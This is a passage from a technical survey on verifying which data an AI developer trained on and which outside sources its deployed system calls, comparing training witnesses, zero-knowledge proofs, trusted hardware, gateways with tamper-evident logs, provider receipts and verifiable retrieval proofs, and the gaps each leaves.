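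*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids storing old checkpoints by rerunning steps during training. A recorder on the trainer's machines signs an entry for each step, with hashes of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It reruns randomly chosen steps and then discards the saved weights. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once, so a rerun is more likely to expose it.

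Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This makes it the most practical of the rerunning methods, but its security depends on who controls the recorder. The practical version relies on obfuscated code that the trainer supposedly can't copy, alter or imitate. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machines and has a clear motive to study the code.

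The records let a verifier ask whether the trainer used a given sample. But the verifier needs both the training data and the model to catch a trainer that falsely claims to have left a sample out, so the publisher would still have to rely on an auditor with access to both.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training could cover every step without revealing the data. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a stated training algorithm produces the model from the dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models made of decision trees, requires that an honest trainer can always produce such a proof, that anyone who produces one must know a dataset that yields the model, and that the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond their commitments.

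These proofs also address the objection about randomness by using exact integer arithmetic, so the same data and random seed always give the same weights. The developer has to train the model with that arithmetic or prove that its ordinary calculation was close enough.

The proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how to change each weight, and the change itself at every training step. The table gives results collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and, for zkDL, in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

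| System | Type of model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |

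zkDL and Kaizen ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the large gap between their speeds is not a direct measure of progress. Neither is close to the scale of a current language model. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take about six months, even for a model with 10 million parameters. If zkDL's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one step of a trillion-parameter model could take 28 hours, before allowing for larger batches.

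The protocol by Liang and colleagues reaches 13 billion parameters because it does not prove how the model was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then chooses some text. The developer proves the committed model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues estimate from tests of the separate operations that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof for 512 tokens takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

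The publisher could use this method to test articles from its archive, and the developer couldn't substitute a different model for the test. But an unusually low loss would only suggest that the model was trained on an article. Sharma explains why this kind of test, known as *membership inference*, doesn't prove it. To know how often the test gives a false positive, the publisher would need a comparable model trained without the article, and it can't build one without knowing the rest of the training data.

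Even a complete proof of training has to cover the starting weights. If the developer started from a model that had already learned the archive, a valid proof of its later training would not reveal this. The proof also does not restrict what the committed dataset contains, so the developer must also prove that every example came from a listed source.

### Checking each sample against an authorised set

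In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) proposed combining the two proofs. A government agency would verify the training, and copyright owners could then ask whether the committed training set contained their work. Sun and Zhang published measurements only for this second part. Checking that 1,000 images were absent from a training set of 50,000 took 53 milliseconds.

Sharma, whose thesis at TU Delft supplied the earlier example of a bank and its stolen records (the co-author of *Training Witnesses* is a different Sharma), built and tested both parts:

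1. Before training, the bank commits to its records in a zero-knowledge set.
2. The trainer commits to its training data.
3. After training, the trainer submits a proof that it carried out each step correctly on the committed data.
4. The auditor checks this proof and learns which training samples are in the bank's set, without seeing the contents of any record.

For an audit of allowed sources, the set could contain every item the 300 providers supplied, and the auditor would require every training sample to be in it. Alternatively, the publisher could commit to its archive, and the auditor could require that no training sample be in that archive.

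Sharma tested the protocol on credit card data with up to 23 facts about each customer. With batches of 256 samples, proving each step took about 3 seconds and 80 KB, and checking it took half a second. These figures exclude the membership checks. When Sharma mixed the bank's records with others in different proportions, the protocol identified all of the bank's records and none of the others.

The protocol works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. More fundamentally, the training proof uses one commitment for each column of the data table, while the membership check uses one for each row, and nothing yet forces the columns and rows to hold the same data. A dishonest trainer could use the bank's records in the columns and harmless ones in the rows, and both proofs would be valid. The protocol therefore can't yet show that the records checked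 are the ones used in training. Sharma calls a fix for this the highest priority for future work.

### Trusted hardware with a log

Trusted hardware replaces these computationally demanding proofs with a signature from a chip. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it is running. The auditor needn't repeat any of the training, so the randomness Allen and colleagues describe no longer matters.

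Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combine such hardware with a transparency log. Atlas works as follows:

1. It hashes every dataset, model and settings file that enters a stage of the work.
2. It runs that stage in a trusted execution environment based on Intel's TDX technology.
3. It signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs, and includes the hash of the attestation for each input, so that the stages form a chain.
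4. It adds the record to a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype in two case studies. In the first, they adapted BERT, a language model from 2018, to a specific task and followed it through to deployment. In the second, they trained versions of BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, based on two existing models with about 2 billion parameters each. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all their tests, and checking time grew in proportion to model size. They describe the performance tests as preliminary and do not give separate overheads for the two cases.

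With this approach, the developer could enforce its list during training. The training program would reject any file without an inclusion proof for version 1, and the attestation would show that the program included this rule. The auditor would have to read the program to confirm that it had no other way to load data. Both case studies also started from existing models, so their records covered only the final stage of training, not the data used to train BERT or the two base models.

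Atlas requires trust in the hardware, the log's operator and whoever checks the attestations. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation here because a large developer may own the machines.

The protection was also weaker for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training. Spoczynski and colleagues left training across several machines for future work. Newer graphics processors have their own protected modes, but Allen and colleagues warned in August 2026 that training in these modes has substantial overheads because the chips have to encrypt data as it moves in and out.

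Allen and colleagues also describe how to link the training data to its source with an *oracle*, a tool that proves a file came from a particular website without requiring any change to the website. An oracle could show that an article came from Harbour Press's site, which is better evidence than the developer's own label, but it can't prove that Harbour Press had the right to license the article.

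### What each method assumes, reveals and costs

| Method | Assumes | Reveals | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-Trac's logs | The operator logs every use | Log entries, to authorised people | 1.02 to 2.9 times the training time | Small image and brain-scan models |
| Transcripts (Choi and colleagues) | Any undisclosed data is large enough to notice | Data, code and weights, to the verifier | 1.3% of training, plus reruns | 1 billion parameters |
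| SciCheck | Hidden draws and one continuous run | Training data and sampled checkpoints, to the verifier | 1.5 to 2.3 times a retraining | 500,000 parameters |
| Training Witnesses | The trainer can't forge the recorder | A public certificate; training data too for some checks | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Sound cryptography and checked starting weights | Almost nothing | Up to 15 minutes per step | 10 million parameters |
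| Sharma's protocol | Both commitments hold the same data | Which samples are in the owner's set | 3 seconds per step, plus 4.5 milliseconds per sample | Regression with 23 features |
| Atlas | Secure chips and an honest log operator | Hashes and signed records | Under 8% more training time | 2 billion parameters |

No one in these tests verified the training data of a model with more than about 2 billion parameters. For a large developer, the most realistic combination is probably a complete batch log, trusted hardware and random reruns by an auditor. An attacker would have to defeat the hardware and produce false records that the reruns don't expose. The developer has to set all this up before training starts, because it can't recreate missing checkpoints and attestations when a publisher later complains.

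### Forbidden copies inside allowed sources

A perfect record of training can't settle the publisher's complaint if the archive came through the firm that resells crawled pages. The developer's inclusion proofs would be valid, the reruns would match and the attestations would be genuine, but membership checks on individual articles would miss any that the reseller had edited, even slightly.

Rewritten text is even harder to trace to its source. If an approved vendor used a model to summarise the articles, the training data would contain facts from the archive but none of its sentences.

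The developer can also use a source without putting it in a batch. It might train a filter on the archive to recognise good journalism, then use the filter to choose articles from approved providers. Or it might test several versions of the model on questions from the archive and release the one that scores best. SciCheck, for example, verifies only the run the trainer submits, not the experiments that led to it.

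*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model did not use a given dataset as an unsolved problem. The publisher's most practical option is to give its archive to an auditor who can search the training data for near copies. The search would find lightly edited articles, including those that came through the reseller, but probably not summaries. The auditor would also need the batch log to show that the search covered all the data the developer used.

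## Tying the list to the sources called while the system runs

A batch log covers what went into the model's weights. The released system may also fetch documents, call other companies' models and use tool servers each time it answers a question. These calls are easier to check than training in one respect, because they leave the developer's network. The developer can therefore send them all through one point, and another company sees them arrive.

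### The path of one call

That point is a *gateway*, a server that receives every outgoing request and decides whether to forward it. Suppose the provider that the developer dropped from version 2 is Lantern, which sold it training data and also runs a news-search server. Harbour Press, which is on both versions, runs a server for searching its archive. On 5 October a user asks about a port strike, and the model requests a search on each server. The gateway handles each request as follows:

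1. It gives the request the next number and saves that number.
2. It translates the server's address into the identifier used in the allowed list.
3. It finds the version of the list in force at that moment, looks up the identifier and checks that the entry permits this use.
4. It saves a *permission record* with the request's number, the time, the identifier, the list's version and root, the decision and a salted hash of the request.
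5. If the decision is "allow", it sends the request.
6. It saves an *outcome record*, which states whether the call was a success, an error or a refusal and includes a hash of any reply.
7. It submits the records to a log that the developer doesn't run.

| Request | Provider | Time | Governing version | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,817 | Harbour Press | 5 October, 10:00:02 | 2 | Allow | Success, with a hash of the reply |
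| 4,818 | Lantern | 5 October, 10:00:02 | 2 | Deny | Refusal, nothing sent |

The gateway can attach a membership proof to each decision to allow a source and a proof of absence to each refusal, so that an auditor can check both proofs against the logged root.

If the system had called Lantern on 20 August, version 1 would have applied and "allow" would have been correct. Version 1 also applies to a call that starts just before midnight on 31 August and ends just after, because the gateway decides before it sends the request. The root in the permission record helps an auditor find a gateway that missed the change. If a record from October contains version 1's root, the gateway was using an old copy of the list.

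The gateway has to save its decision before it sends the request, or a crash could leave a call unrecorded. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, requires the software to hold back an action if it can't save the record. Its signed receipts copy the policy commitment from the original record instead of recomputing it from the current policy file. A receipt issued in December for the August call to Lantern would therefore still refer to version 1.

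*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain a user's whole task and personal data that the system retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target. Storing salted hashes instead reduces the risk, but the developer must then keep the original requests and salts secure for the auditor.

### Finding missing records

An auditor can find some omissions from the gateway's records alone. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes numbering an agent's records from zero and chaining them with hashes, much like linked timestamps. An independent custodian rejects any record with the wrong number or previous hash. If the developer later deleted record 4,818, the jump from 4,817 to 4,819 would expose the deletion. Emirdag's claim that a gap would reveal suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the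 records seems too optimistic, because the proposal lets the operator's own software assign the numbers. That software could leave out the call to Lantern and give 4,818 to the next request.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a rule for systems that refuse to generate harmful content. Every logged attempt must have exactly one outcome, and the system must log the attempt before it evaluates the request, so that it can't log only the harmless ones. This is why the gateway in the example saves a number before it consults the list. For calls to sources, the rule becomes

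attempts = successes + refusals + errors.

Suppose the October log has 10,000 attempts, 9,900 successes, 60 refusals and 39 errors. One call is unaccounted for. It may still be in progress, so the developer should set a time limit for recording outcomes. The auditor also has to match the individual records, because the totals would still agree if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. The log's operator doesn't enforce the rule, so it has an effect only if an auditor checks.

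Neither method can find a call that the gateway never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no method can if it relies only on records written by the audited party. The system might call only Harbour Press, or it might also call Lantern and leave no record. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the system called Lantern, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the missing call changes no signed entry.

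Disproving the developer's claim takes much less evidence. One authenticated October call to Lantern is enough, however many other records are missing.

### Records kept by the provider

To support the claim, the auditor needs records that the developer doesn't write. The auditor can compare the gateway's log with the provider's. A call that appears only in the provider's log may have bypassed the gateway. If a call appears only in the gateway's log, it may have been fabricated, or the provider may have lost its record.

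Zhao and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an invented case. An agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four. They still classify the fourth as undecidable, because people use the same account and one of them might have sent it. It would be equally unclear who made a call in Lantern's log if the developer's employees shared an account with the AI system, so the system should have its own.

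Few agents have such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the *harness*, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. Five harnesses ran fourteen tasks, and AI examiners from three vendors and a human panel read the records. The best of these reviewers noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao and colleagues cite another result from this work, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the proof.

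Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol called Sello that would give providers a standard way to keep these records:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The provider handles the request and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and reply.
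3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it and publishes it in a public log with witnesses.
4. The owner finds the receipt by the token's hash and decrypts it.

Figuera designed Sello for owners who distrust the company that runs their agent. In an audit of the developer, the encryption key should belong to the auditor, and the developer would have to disclose every token it used. The developer could still hide calls made with an undisclosed token. Figuera acknowledges that providers currently have no reason to issue receipts. Sello also relies on the log's time to judge whether a provider signed a receipt before the provider's key was revoked. Sello's first version uses Sigstore's Rekor log, and outsiders can't verify the clock in Rekor version 1.

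*Agent Authenticator* (2026) requires less of providers. Each call includes the latest hash in the caller's chain of records, and the provider only has to keep that hash to be able to show later that the log was rewritten. Users can also help expose changes. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a user files a signed checkpoint containing the number of records in a session and their hash, so later changes to those records can be detected.

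For all these comparisons, the auditor needs to know which providers to ask. The auditor can find Harbour Press on the list and Lantern in the developer's record of withdrawals, but a provider the developer has only ever used in secret appears in neither.

### Bypass and collusion

The gateway's records are incomplete if the system has another way to reach the internet. An engineer might forget to close a direct connection they opened to fix a fault, or the developer might run a second tool with its own Lantern account. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, warns that permission records can't stop an agent from reaching a provider by a route that the recording software doesn't monitor.

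The developer can make the gateway harder to bypass by blocking all other outgoing traffic and keeping the providers' access keys inside it. *Agent Authenticator* describes the second approach, in which every call that needs a credential must go through the gateway for a signature. The gateway also emits a signed signal at regular intervals, so switching it off leaves a provable gap in the signals. But a system can fetch a public web page without a credential, and the developer could still open a second account elsewhere.

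If the gateway and the provider collude, both can omit a call and their logs will match. They could also log every call and still hide the source. Harbour Press could forward searches to Lantern and return the results as its own, and both logs would correctly show a call to Harbour Press. Sello assumes that at least one of the providers an agent calls is honest, but an honest provider elsewhere can't expose this arrangement. The auditor would need evidence from a third party, such as Lantern's invoices or a network company's traffic records.

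### Signed requests to tool servers

Many systems call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP doesn't require a signature on each tool request. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) tests a checkpoint that adds one. The checkpoint turns each request into a *manifest*, which states the task, the tool, the permitted scope and the time. It puts the manifest in a canonical encoding, checks it against the policy, signs it, verifies the signature and logs the manifest before the tool runs.

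Jamshidi and colleagues gave the same structured prompt to GPT-5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and processed synthetic batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests. They inserted invalid ones, including expired requests, replays of old requests, false signatures and requests for tools outside the policy. In four simulated settings (healthcare, finance, document retrieval and groups of agents), the checkpoint rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid requests. Verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average. They then switched off one component at a time:

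| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Replays detected | Audit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No check on age | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No canonical encoding | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

These numbers should be treated with caution. The table of experimental settings still contains placeholders such as "Specify actual value" and doesn't specify the signature scheme or the number of runs, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly. Checks this mechanical should also catch every expired or wrongly signed request, so the roughly 1% they missed needs an explanation. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded at any batch size, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute largely to delays in telling the verifier about revoked keys. If a gateway rejected many legitimate requests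 for this reason, engineers would be tempted to bypass it.

The design also falls short of what an audit of sources needs. It logs only accepted requests, so it would record the search at Harbour Press but not the refused one at Lantern, and an auditor couldn't apply the one-outcome rule. Jamshidi and colleagues also exclude insiders and malicious verification servers from their threat model, but in an audit the developer is under suspicion and may run the server. A signed manifest identifies the tool the system asked for, but not the sources the tool consulted.

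### Proposals for recording agents' actions

The drafts by Emirdag, Kamimura, Munoz and Rampalli all build on SCITT, the supply-chain standard for signed statements and receipts. They are individual Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF, and none is an adopted standard. Each version expires after six months, and the April version of Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026.

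| Draft | What it records | Main gap for an audit of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Munoz | The decision before a call, and the outcome after it | Its software doesn't yet produce every outcome record |
| Emirdag | Important actions, with the tools used | Merely reading a document may not count as an important action |
| Kamimura | Requests for content, and their outcomes | It covers refusals to generate content, not calls to sources |
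| Rampalli | References to an action's permission and to the origin of stored information | The references may be false |

Munoz's draft is the closest match to the gateway in the example. Its permission record, called a Permit, names the policy version and includes a hash of the approved request. A *closure record* is meant to include a hash of the request that was sent, and a verifier must check that the two hashes match. But in the current software the second hash is a copy of the first, so the check can reveal that somebody replaced a record, but not that the software sent a different request. The software does compare the real requests just before sending, but it keeps no separate signed record of that check. Munoz acknowledges this, and also that the software doesn't yet produce signatures in the format SCITT requires.

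Munoz allows the company that issues the records to run the log too, while Emirdag considers the protection void in that case and requires an independent custodian. Emirdag's rule is better for auditing the developer. But even an independent custodian could collude with the operator, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system.

An IETF working group's draft on identity for AI agents requires audit records that reveal tampering. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum fields leave out an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A record of a call to a source could therefore show that the system fetched a web page but not which one. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it also doesn't specify which records would settle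 a claim.

*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) covers information that an agent stored earlier. An Agent Action Capsule, defined in another individual draft, records what an agent did. Rampalli adds to the capsule a reference to the permission for the action and a hash that commits to the agent's memory, including where each item came from. A verifier has to follow and check both references, because their presence shows only that the producer claims to have the evidence.

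### Retrieval from a committed collection

Stored information is a problem for the gateway because the system can use it without making an outside call. If the system saved Lantern's articles in August, it could quote them in October without sending Lantern a request. Many systems keep such documents in a search index. They convert each document into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and answer a question from the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.

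*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search provider can commit to each version of its index and later prove that a result came from that version. The search measures the distance from the question to the centre of each group of documents, selects the nearest groups, prepares tables for estimating distances quickly, scores the documents in those groups and returns the best ones. If a user challenges a result, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these steps on the committed index. Such proofs need a fixed number of steps, so V3DB pads every group to the same size. It produces proofs up to 22 times faster than a direct translation of the search into a proof, and a user can check one in milliseconds.

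Searching by group can miss a closer document in a group that the search didn't select. *Atlas: Efficient Verifiable Semantic Search* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a way to prove searches over a graph, where the program moves from document to document towards the question. This system is unrelated to the Atlas for training records. The path's length varies, so the system limits the number of steps. For an index of a million vectors, a 16.5 kB proof took 0.8 seconds to produce and 40 milliseconds to check. For 100 million vectors, a proof took 2 seconds to produce. These times are practical for disputed answers, and perhaps for routine use.

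But a valid proof doesn't show that the index contains only listed sources. Avramov and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover how the index is built, and Qiu and colleagues leave other tools, such as transparency logs, to establish which version is current. The developer could therefore keep answering from its August index, with Lantern's articles in it, and every proof would pass. To prevent this, the developer should build a new index without those articles when version 2 takes effect, and log the new commitment together with the hash of version 2. An auditor then has to check that every document in the new index comes from a listed source.

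Once the auditor has done that, an ordinary inclusion proof is enough to show that a quoted passage came from the approved collection. The more elaborate search proof shows that the developer didn't skip a better match or promote a favoured one. Users care more about this than the publisher with the paywalled archive does. Neither proof shows that the model based its answer on the passages it received. It may have used what it learned in training, including from the data Lantern sold the developer before the spring.
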